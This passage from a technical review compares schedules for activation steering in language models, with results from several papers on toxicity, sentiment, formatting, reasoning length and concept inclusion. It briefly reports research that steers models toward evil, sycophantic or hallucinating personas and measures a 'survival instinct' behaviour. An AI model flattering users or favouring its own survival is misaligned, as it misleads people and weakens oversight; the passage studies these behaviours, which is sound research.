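Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of setting the strength of the same steering vector. One kept the strength constant. The other used human annotations to apply a high strength at words for objects, whether or not the objects were in the picture, and a low strength elsewhere. The constant edit substantially changed the probabilities of many background words and of words for objects that were in the picture. The varying edit concentrated its effect on the relevant words.

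This comparison is useful because it shows that a constant edit has side effects on words unrelated to its purpose. Something similar may have happened when the present-tense vector described earlier changed the topic of a sentence. The second half of the comparison isn't surprising, since weak edits should have weak effects. The test also illustrates particular responses and doesn't average over a dataset.

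The side effects also appear in complete descriptions. A constant edit reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained an invented object from 36.4% to 28.1%, but it also reduced the share of real objects they mentioned from 50.3% to 44.5%. When Zhang and colleagues varied the edit's strength according to how much the image affected each next word, 19.7% of descriptions contained an invented object, and the descriptions overall mentioned 51.8% of real objects. Varying the strength roughly doubled the time per token, from 31 to 64 milliseconds, because the model had to process each step both with and without the image.

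### Summaries with invented good news

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested how far steering can go before it damages summaries. They used 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to summarize chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They computed vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity as differences in mean hidden states at the last token of 100 pairs of texts. Like contrastive activation addition, this method takes a vector from one position in the text a model reads and applies it at many positions in the text it writes.

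The vectors controlled topic, sentiment and readability in all the datasets. Beyond a strength of about 2, the models first invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that the article didn't mention. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Sentiment vectors caused more invented facts than readability vectors, perhaps because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its facts, but must include happy events to make news cheerful.

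Toxicity was the hardest to induce because the models' safety training counteracted the vector until it was strong enough to ruin the text. The output was then often a loop of toxic words. Larger models tolerated strong steering better than small ones.

These experiments measure the harm from increasing the strength, but don't include a brief edit for comparison. A single strong edit might lead the model to invent less, because it could return to the article afterwards, but it might also change the summary's tone less. Zhu and Zhu made a similar comparison on other tasks and found that editing the whole response reduced the model's ability more than editing a short prefix.

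### Why a strength of 5 can do more damage than 50

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* gives a maximum strength for each of four sets of positions. The maximum is the lowest strength at which most outputs start to become incoherent, so the useful range lies below it. The vectors were differences in means, read at the last prompt token, and responses had at most 32 tokens. The last column below is a rough calculation of the total amount added in Gemma, for a 20-token prompt and a 32-token response:

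| Positions edited | Maximum, Gemma-2B | Maximum, LLaMA2-7B | Strength × tokens, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Final prompt token | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 | 1,600 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 | 156 |

In the last column, the total amount Gemma tolerated was 16 times as large over the output as over the prompt, so damage doesn't depend only on the total amount added.

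One possible reason is that an output-only edit leaves the question's hidden states unchanged, so each new token can still attend to them even if the response becomes strange. If the edit covers the whole prompt, every word of the response depends on an altered version of the question. The prompt also includes the first token of the text, which is usually an attention sink, so editing it may disturb the model more than editing an ordinary word. Repeating the test without editing that token would help separate these explanations.

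Editing both parts is worse than the separate limits suggest. If the damage from each part simply added up, Gemma's limit λ for all tokens would satisfy

λ/5 + λ/50 = 1

which gives about 4.5. The actual value was 3. For LLaMA, the same calculation gives 4.7, and the actual value was again 3. The prompt and output edits may therefore reinforce each other, though the researchers chose these round numbers by trial, so the gap could partly be a matter of precision.

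The test limits responses to 32 tokens, so repetition that begins later can't appear. The maximum for output edits might therefore be lower in long responses. The maximum for the final prompt token might change less, because that schedule makes no edits during the response.

The table shows why comparing edits at equal strength can mislead. At a strength of 5, an edit to the whole prompt is about to break the text, while an edit to the final prompt token is only a tenth of the way through its usable range in Gemma. An experiment that used 5 for both could wrongly conclude that a one-time edit has little effect, because the strength was set too low for it.

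The only fair way to compare schedules is to measure both the behaviour and the damage at several strengths, to see which schedule gives more of the behaviour for the same damage. Setting every schedule to its maximum strength isn't a fair comparison, because a high maximum may mean that the model still works well under the edit or that the edit does very little. An edit with no effect would have no maximum.

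Some evidence suggests that prompt edits have stronger benefits as well as stronger side effects. In the experiment on compassion and honesty described earlier, editing the prompt and response together gave higher peak scores than editing the response alone. The prompt's low tolerance for edits is therefore a reason to edit it at a lower strength, rather than to leave it unedited.

### Steering compared with a written instruction

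*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the obvious alternative, a written instruction, on 500 concepts in instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to answer ordinary requests while including a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for answering the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

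score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

A response that gets 2 points for the concept and 1 for each of the other two scores gets 1.2 overall. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't make up for broken text by mentioning the bridge more often. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method competitive with them was a new one that Wu and colleagues trained to both detect and steer concepts. Their difference-in-means vectors used the states of all tokens in the examples, so reading from a single token can't explain why those vectors did worse than prompting.

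Wu and colleagues didn't compare schedules, so a brief edit might have scored better or worse. But the success of prompting counts against premise 4, because a few words in the prompt kept a concept in a long answer.

Later comparisons of steering and prompting are less one-sided. Braun and colleagues found that steering controlled news summaries more strongly than prompting in small models and about equally in large ones. For Llama 1B, an instruction to be positive raised the summaries' average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. However, strong steering reduced the quality of the summaries, while prompting had almost no effect on it.

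The 2025 survey reports that steering tends to control behaviour better than prompting. Part of the disagreement with AxBench may come from how the methods were scored, because a method that exaggerates a concept does well on a test that measures only that concept.

People can also combine steering with instructions. With suitable instructions, a steering strength of about 0.5 moved the sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries as far as steering alone did at 1.5. The edit at each token can be smaller because the instructions produce part of the shift. Braun and colleagues found that, at moderate strengths, this combination gave the best balance of control and quality.

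### When repeated edits are worth their cost

Continuous editing makes most sense when every word has to show the behaviour. Xie argues that constant strength suits persistent behaviours, such as a particular sentiment, and tested it on formatting rules. One task was to answer entirely in lower case, so a single capital letter counted as a failure. Gemma-2-9B never succeeded without an instruction or steering. It succeeded 80.0% of the time with a written instruction and 95.6% of the time with a constant edit and no instruction.

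Upper case was harder. The instruction succeeded 70.1% of the time, a difference-in-means vector 65.5%, and the best single feature 81.6%. These figures measure only whether the format was right, not how the quality of the answers changed. Xie also didn't test a brief edit on these tasks, though a few lower-case words at the start might have been enough to keep the rest in lower case.

A continuous edit also has an advantage when the prompt asks for the opposite behaviour. The model can attend to the opposing instruction at every step, so a single early edit has to counteract it for the whole response. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tests a short-answer version of this case, using system prompts that told the 13-billion-parameter model to avoid each behaviour. For survival instinct, the probability of the matching answer was 0.35 with no system prompt, 0.26 with the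 opposing prompt, and 0.54 with both that prompt and the steering vector. For six of the seven behaviours, steering more than cancelled the instruction. The answers were again single letters, so it is still mostly a prediction that the advantage holds across a whole response.

Editing every token is also practical because the developer doesn't need to know in advance where the model will make the important choice. A model writing in Chinese, for example, may slip into English at any word. A constant edit is already in place when that is about to happen, whereas a rule that chooses tokens has to detect that a slip is coming.

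Such a rule can also skip useful edits. Braun and colleagues tried skipping the edit whenever the current state was already further along the vector than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the summaries but weakened control, especially over readability. The averages varied a lot between settings, so it is uncertain how much control was lost, but some of the skipped edits had apparently been helping.

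## Choosing which tokens to edit

A rule for choosing tokens is useful only if it works better than choosing the same number of tokens at random. For reducing toxicity, random choice works quite well.

### Random tokens and opening blocks

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi and colleagues edited each token with probability p, independently of the others. They built vectors for toxicity, fear and sadness from sparse-autoencoder features. They set the strength just below the point where editing every token made the text much worse, and kept it the same for every value of p. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing half the tokens gave over 95% of the full edit's reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, getting over 75% of the full effect required editing about 70% of the tokens.

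The difference between tasks is clearer in Gemma-2 2B, where the scores are changes in a classifier's probability:

| p | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Editing a tenth of the tokens gave 46% of the toxicity reduction seen at p = 0.9, but only 5% of the increase in fear. Perhaps editing a few tokens is enough to keep a model away from an insult, while making neutral text fearful requires editing more of them. The first rows probably understate what sparse edits can do, because the strength stayed fixed even though the best strength rises as p falls.

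Text quality got steadily worse as p increased and more tokens were edited. Both repetition and perplexity (how improbable the text is under a separate language model) rose. All these runs used three safeguards: rescaling each edited state to its original length, capping how far it could lie along the vector, and penalising repeated words. In one test the safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30, so adding the vector without them might do more damage at the same p.

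The second schedule in the paper edits an opening block of 32 or 64 tokens and makes one random draw for the whole response. At p = 0.5, half the responses get the entire block and half get no edit. (The paper's formula counts the block from the start of the prompt, but the reported shares of edited response tokens fit a block at the start of the response.) The block did worse than random tokens at the same p, but its averages include all the responses that got no edit. Dividing each average by p gives a rough estimate for the responses that did get one:

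| Tokens edited | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| First 32 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| First 64 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| Random 90% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

By this estimate, editing the first 32 tokens reduced toxicity nearly as much as editing almost all of them, and editing the next 32 added little. Fear seems to require editing more tokens. Responses had at most 128 tokens, so the first 32 made up at least a quarter of each response.

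### A gate that takes recent tokens into account

*Right Token, Right Time* directly tests choosing tokens by the model's state. Eshraghi and colleagues varied only the rule for choosing tokens. Every rule used the same vector, layer, strength, safeguards and budget (the share of tokens it may edit).

Their simpler rule, CFP, takes the dot product of the current hidden state with the desired direction and edits the token if the result is below a threshold. This spares the tokens that already agree with the target behaviour. Their second rule, CLABS, also considers the tokens just before. With the default settings, it works like this at each token t:

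1. Measure the alignment ŝ_t, which is the same dot product expressed in standard deviations above or below its average.
2. Compute the shortfall from a target: e_t = 0.75 − ŝ_t.
3. Update a running average of shortfalls: ē_t = 0.8·ē_{t−1} + 0.2·e_t.
4. Set the probability of an edit: p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2·ē_t, kept between 0 and 1.
5. Edit the token with probability p_t.

The researchers choose the constant p_0 in advance so that the rule uses its budget on average. Suppose p_0 is −0.3 and a token has average alignment, so its shortfall is 0.75. If it is the first token, the running average is 0.15 and the probability of an edit is 48%. If it is the tenth such token in a row, the running average is 0.67 and the probability is 58%. The current token affects the probability much more than the history does.

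An ablation on Gemma-2 2B supports this. When half the tokens were edited, choosing them at random reduced toxicity by 0.12, a rule using only the history by 0.15, a rule using only the current token by 0.21, and the full rule by 0.24. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.03, so the benefit of using the current token is clear, but the extra benefit of history is less certain.

The choice of tokens mattered most when the budget allowed few edits. At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS changed behaviour two to three times as much as either random choice or rules that edit where the model is uncertain about the next word. With about half the tokens edited, CLABS had 89% to 92% of the effect on fear and sadness that editing every token had. At larger budgets, the rules had similar effects because they edited mostly the same tokens.

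Even at loose budgets, though, text quality differed a lot. These are perplexities for Gemma-2 2B when it answered general instructions with the toxicity vector on:

| Share of tokens edited | Random | CFP | CLABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

The figure was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token edited. Leaving a random fifth of the tokens unedited therefore hardly helped, while leaving the best-aligned fifth unedited prevented most of the damage. Much of the harm from editing every token may come from changing states that are already well aligned.

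Two language models also judged whether the steered answers were better than the unsteered ones. With the toxicity vector, both judges preferred the CFP and CLABS answers at every budget. But the steered models were base models without chat training. When asked how to become an author, the unsteered Gemma model replied with a question about how to get published, so improving on its answers is weak evidence that steering would improve a chat assistant's. With the fear vector and half the tokens edited, one judge preferred the steered answer 47% of the time for CFP, 45% for CLABS and 41% for random choice. Editing every token lowered this to 38%.

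A rule that responds to the states it changes could overreact and swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS settles down if alignment follows a simple equation:

ŝ_{t+1} = φ·ŝ_t + constant + g·m_t + noise

Here φ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, and g is the boost from an edit. With the default settings, it is enough for g to be no larger than φ. The equation also implies that the boost from one edit is multiplied by φ at every token, so if φ is 0.6, 13% of the boost is left four tokens later. The proof therefore assumes a version of premise 3 and can't serve as evidence for that premise.

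### Copying the uneven effect of an instruction

The effect of a written instruction could also guide how strongly to edit each token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model answer a prompt that included an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. They then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and took the difference between the two runs' hidden states at each token. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary continuous edit adds the same amount at every token.

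They imitated this unevenness with a small formula that sets the strength from the state itself:

h′ = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z

Training sets the steering vector z, the weights w and the number b by minimising the squared difference between the edited states and those the instruction produced, using only answers in which the instruction worked. A second version instead maximises the probability of the instructed answer.

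The researchers compared learned strengths with constant ones on three personas: evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. They adjusted α until the answers were as coherent as those the instruction produced, and a judge scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. Both kinds of edit in this table come from training on squared differences:

| Model | Constant, one layer | Learned, one layer | Constant, all layers | Learned, all layers | Instruction |
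|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Learned strengths clearly helped when the edit was in one layer, but constant strengths did about as well when all layers were edited. Heyman and Vandeputte found a likely reason by tracking the hidden states through later layers. Right after a constant edit in one layer, the edited states were less similar than unedited states to those produced under an instruction, but they became more similar in later layers. The model seems to redistribute a uniform edit to the tokens where it is useful, so a constant strength may not have the same effect on every token.

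This approach is in some tension with CFP, which edits the tokens with the lowest alignment and so tends to even alignment out. Heyman and Vandeputte argue that instructions don't have this effect. They tested a method by Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues that evens alignment out by raising each state's alignment to a typical level. On instructions about the format of an answer, it got the format right in 20% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. Learned strengths in one layer got it right in 55% to 66% of cases when trained to make the instructed answer probable, but in only 22% to 48% when trained to copy the instruction's hidden states. In three of the four models, the scores from the second kind of training were within three points of those from Stolfo's method. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training objective, and the experiment doesn't settle which tokens should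 be edited more strongly.

### Reading several tokens and writing at one

*PIXEL* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also computes a strength from the hidden state, but it uses geometry instead of training. It compares a plain question with the same question plus a general instruction, such as to avoid repeating myths. It takes the difference in hidden states at the final prompt token and a second difference averaged over the last tenth of the prompt tokens (at least three and at most eight). The steering vector combines the two.

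Next, PIXEL finds the smallest edit that turns the state close enough to the vector. Let v have length 1, let a be the part of the state h that lies along v, and let B be the length of the rest. To reach a cosine similarity of s, the strength must be

α = max(0, B·s/√(1 − s²) − a)

If a = 3, B = 4 and s = 0.85, then α is about 3.5. A state that already meets the target gets no edit. The smallest edit that meets the target can still be large. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a state is often nearly perpendicular to a given vector, so a is close to 0 and B is close to the full length of the state. The targets Yu and colleagues used, 0.85 and 0.9, would then require an edit 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as the state.

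PIXEL can calculate a strength for any position, but the tested version edits only one. A search on sample questions first picks the layer or block of layers, then tries the final prompt token and its two neighbours and keeps the best. This makes PIXEL close to a one-time edit, with a strength that depends on the question. In Qwen2-7B, it raised a score for refusing unsafe requests from 0.38 to 0.66 and a helpfulness rating from 3.51 to 3.94 out of 4. Accuracy on MMLU rose slightly in all three models tested. Contrastive activation addition reached only 0.40 and 3.73 on the same two measures, but the methods also differ in vector and strength, so these results don't show that the choice of tokens caused the gap.

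The ablations are more informative about which tokens to build the vector from than about which tokens to edit. When Yu and colleagues built the vector from the final prompt token alone, Llama-3-8B chose the true answer 32.0% of the time on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. Adding the average over the last few tokens raised this to 46.8%. The gains were smaller in Qwen (30.5% to 36.4%) and Mistral (31.2% to 34.1%). Replacing the calculated strength with a fixed strength of 1 also lowered most scores, but the researchers didn't tune the fixed value, and a better one might have matched the calculated strength.

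### Paragraph breaks

In VERS, Vitenko selects tokens by the structure of the text, editing only at paragraph breaks in a model's reasoning, which are about 3% to 5% of all tokens. After a break, the model either continues with another step of the solution or raises a new doubt. The edits are meant to influence which of these happens and leave everything else unchanged.

To build the vector, Vitenko trained one companion model to describe a hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B in words and another to turn such a description back into a hidden state. One correct solution contained 35 breaks followed by a doubt such as "Wait". Vitenko edited the description of the hidden state at each break so that it predicted a further step instead, turned the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, and averaged the differences between them. A single weak edit just before a "Wait" paragraph reduced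 the share of continuations that began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length reduced it only to 94.1%.

The full method adds one fixed vector at every break from the 256th generated token onward:

| Questions | Accuracy without steering | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 points |
| MATH-500 | 91.15% | 31.3% | −3.05 points |
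| Competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 points |

An instruction to be concise saved 34.9% on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy, so the advantage over prompting is modest there.

The result reported earlier, that the effect did not fade up to the fiftieth paragraph, comes from a separate test with an earlier version of the vector. A random vector at the same breaks had little effect, with 43.1% of the 31st to 50th paragraphs beginning with doubt, against 46.8% without steering. The repeated edits did no obvious cumulative damage, since paragraphs stayed about the same length and repetition fell. However, the detector recognises only English expressions of doubt, and at full steering strength the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to competition problems.

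A much cruder method achieved most of the same saving. On 400 MATH questions, Vitenko blocked words such as "Wait" and "But" as the first token of a paragraph, at the same breaks. This saved 24.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.62 points, compared with 29.8% and 1.62 points for the vector at half strength. Much of the vector's effect may therefore come from the first word of each paragraph, as it came from the first word of the whole response in the experiments on "To" and "Okay".

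Skipping breaks selectively didn't help. Some doubts correct real mistakes, and a probe on the hidden state predicted fairly well whether one of these was about to start (AUROC 0.84). When the probe predicted one, Vitenko left that break and the next three unedited. Compared with skipping the same share of breaks at random, accuracy was 1.0 point lower, a difference that could be chance, and the saving fell from 29.5% to 20.1%. Only 1.8% of doubts in the unsteered solutions corrected real mistakes, so even a good probe would mostly raise false alarms. CFP beat random choice with a cruder signal, probably because alignment with the vector relates directly to how much an edit is likely to change.

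The results show that editing at paragraph breaks is enough for this trait. Vitenko didn't compare these schedules with editing every token, so breaks may not be the best place to edit.

### Vectors trained for four prompt tokens

For all the schedules so far, researchers started with a vector and then looked for good places to add it. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) first choose a few prompt tokens and then train a vector to work there. They make no edits during the response.

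For each concept, they use 72 instructions with responses that include it, and adjust the edit until those responses become probable. The edit is a strength α times a direction v, and they train both together so that nobody has to search for a strength afterwards. One training step changes the edit by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

Bao and colleagues wanted all three terms to stay at a useful size however wide the model is. For a hidden state of n numbers, they therefore started the entries of v at a size proportional to 1/√n and α at a value proportional to √n, and scaled the learning rates the same way. Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 numbers per state, so √n is 48 and α starts at a constant times 48. Smaller starting values and learning rates for α gave clearly weaker vectors.

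They trained separate vectors for each set of positions, which makes the comparison fairer than moving one vector around. The scores below use AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. The first number is the overall score and the second is for including the concept, each at its own best training settings over 10 concepts:

| Tokens edited | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | 0.65, 0.97 | 0.86, 1.17 | 0.93, 1.27 |
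| Whole prompt | 0.54, 1.12 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.88, 1.58 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.97 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69, 0.83 | 0.77, 1.03 | 1.08, 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.92, 1.14 | 1.16, 1.33 |

Editing the whole prompt made the concept most present in the response but gave the lowest overall score in all three models. Editing four tokens, two at each end, gave the best overall score. In a larger test with 500 concepts (100 for Qwen), the best four-token vectors also scored higher than the best full-sequence vectors (0.803 vs. 0.769, 0.905 vs. 0.892, and 1.102 vs. 0.982).

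This is strong evidence against the version of premise 4 that requires an edit at many steps. It also helps explain why some earlier brief edits failed. Bao and colleagues report that the best directions for prompt-only and full-sequence edits differ, so adding a general-purpose vector at one or two tokens may fail even though another vector would work there.

The difference in capability cost was much larger than the difference in control. These are accuracies on a 100-question version of GSM8K while the model was also supposed to include a concept:

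| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Instruction | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Full sequence | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |

These results may not hold for longer prompts. The prompts in the comparison of positions averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens were a fifth to a third of the prompt. On the GSM8K prompts, which had about 1,000 tokens, the four-token edit scored lower on steering than the full-sequence edit in both Gemma models (0.36 against 0.66, and 0.49 against 0.64) but higher in Qwen (1.04 against 0.75). Full-sequence edits were also the most reliable when the prompt told the model to avoid the concept. In addition, a model can include a concept by mentioning it a few times, which is less demanding than keeping up a tone.

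### What the schedules require

| Schedule | Needed in advance | Extra work while the model runs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens or block | A probability | A random draw | Toxicity, fear, sadness |
| CFP and CLABS | A threshold or constant, set on 100 examples | One dot product per token | The same, plus general instructions |
| Learned strengths | An instruction that already works, and training | One dot product per token and edited layer | Personas, formats, languages, 500 concepts |
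| PIXEL | Contrasting prompts and a search for the position | Passes over contrasting versions of each question | Truthfulness, bias, refusal, helpfulness |
| Paragraph breaks | Knowledge of where the behaviour starts | A check for a blank line | Length of mathematical reasoning |
| Trained prompt-only edit | 72 example responses per concept, and training | None after the prompt | 500 concepts |

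Most of these methods add too little computation for it to affect the choice between them. CFP's dot product takes about a millionth of the computation needed to produce a token, far less than the adaptive methods described earlier that run the model twice at every step. The methods differ more in what a developer has to know beforehand. Paragraph breaks are a good place to edit for doubt because doubt tends to begin a paragraph, but there is no equally obvious place to edit for sadness.

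Results from different papers mostly can't be ranked, even when the task looks the same. Randomly editing half the tokens reduced Gemma-2 2B's toxicity by 0.237 in *A Coin Flip Per Token* and by 0.12 in the ablation in *Right Token, Right Time*, but the second experiment used shorter responses and a vector built from different examples. Comparison is also harder because there is no common unit for steering strength.

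Bao and colleagues and Heyman and Vandeputte both tested layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B on AxBench's 500 concepts, so their results can be roughly compared. The edit at four prompt tokens scored 0.905, learned strengths in one layer scored 0.900, and a constant edit in one layer scored 0.903. A written instruction scored 1.075. The three edits scored almost the same despite their very different schedules. Changing how Heyman and Vandeputte trained the constant edit, without changing its schedule, raised its score from 0.633 to 0.903.
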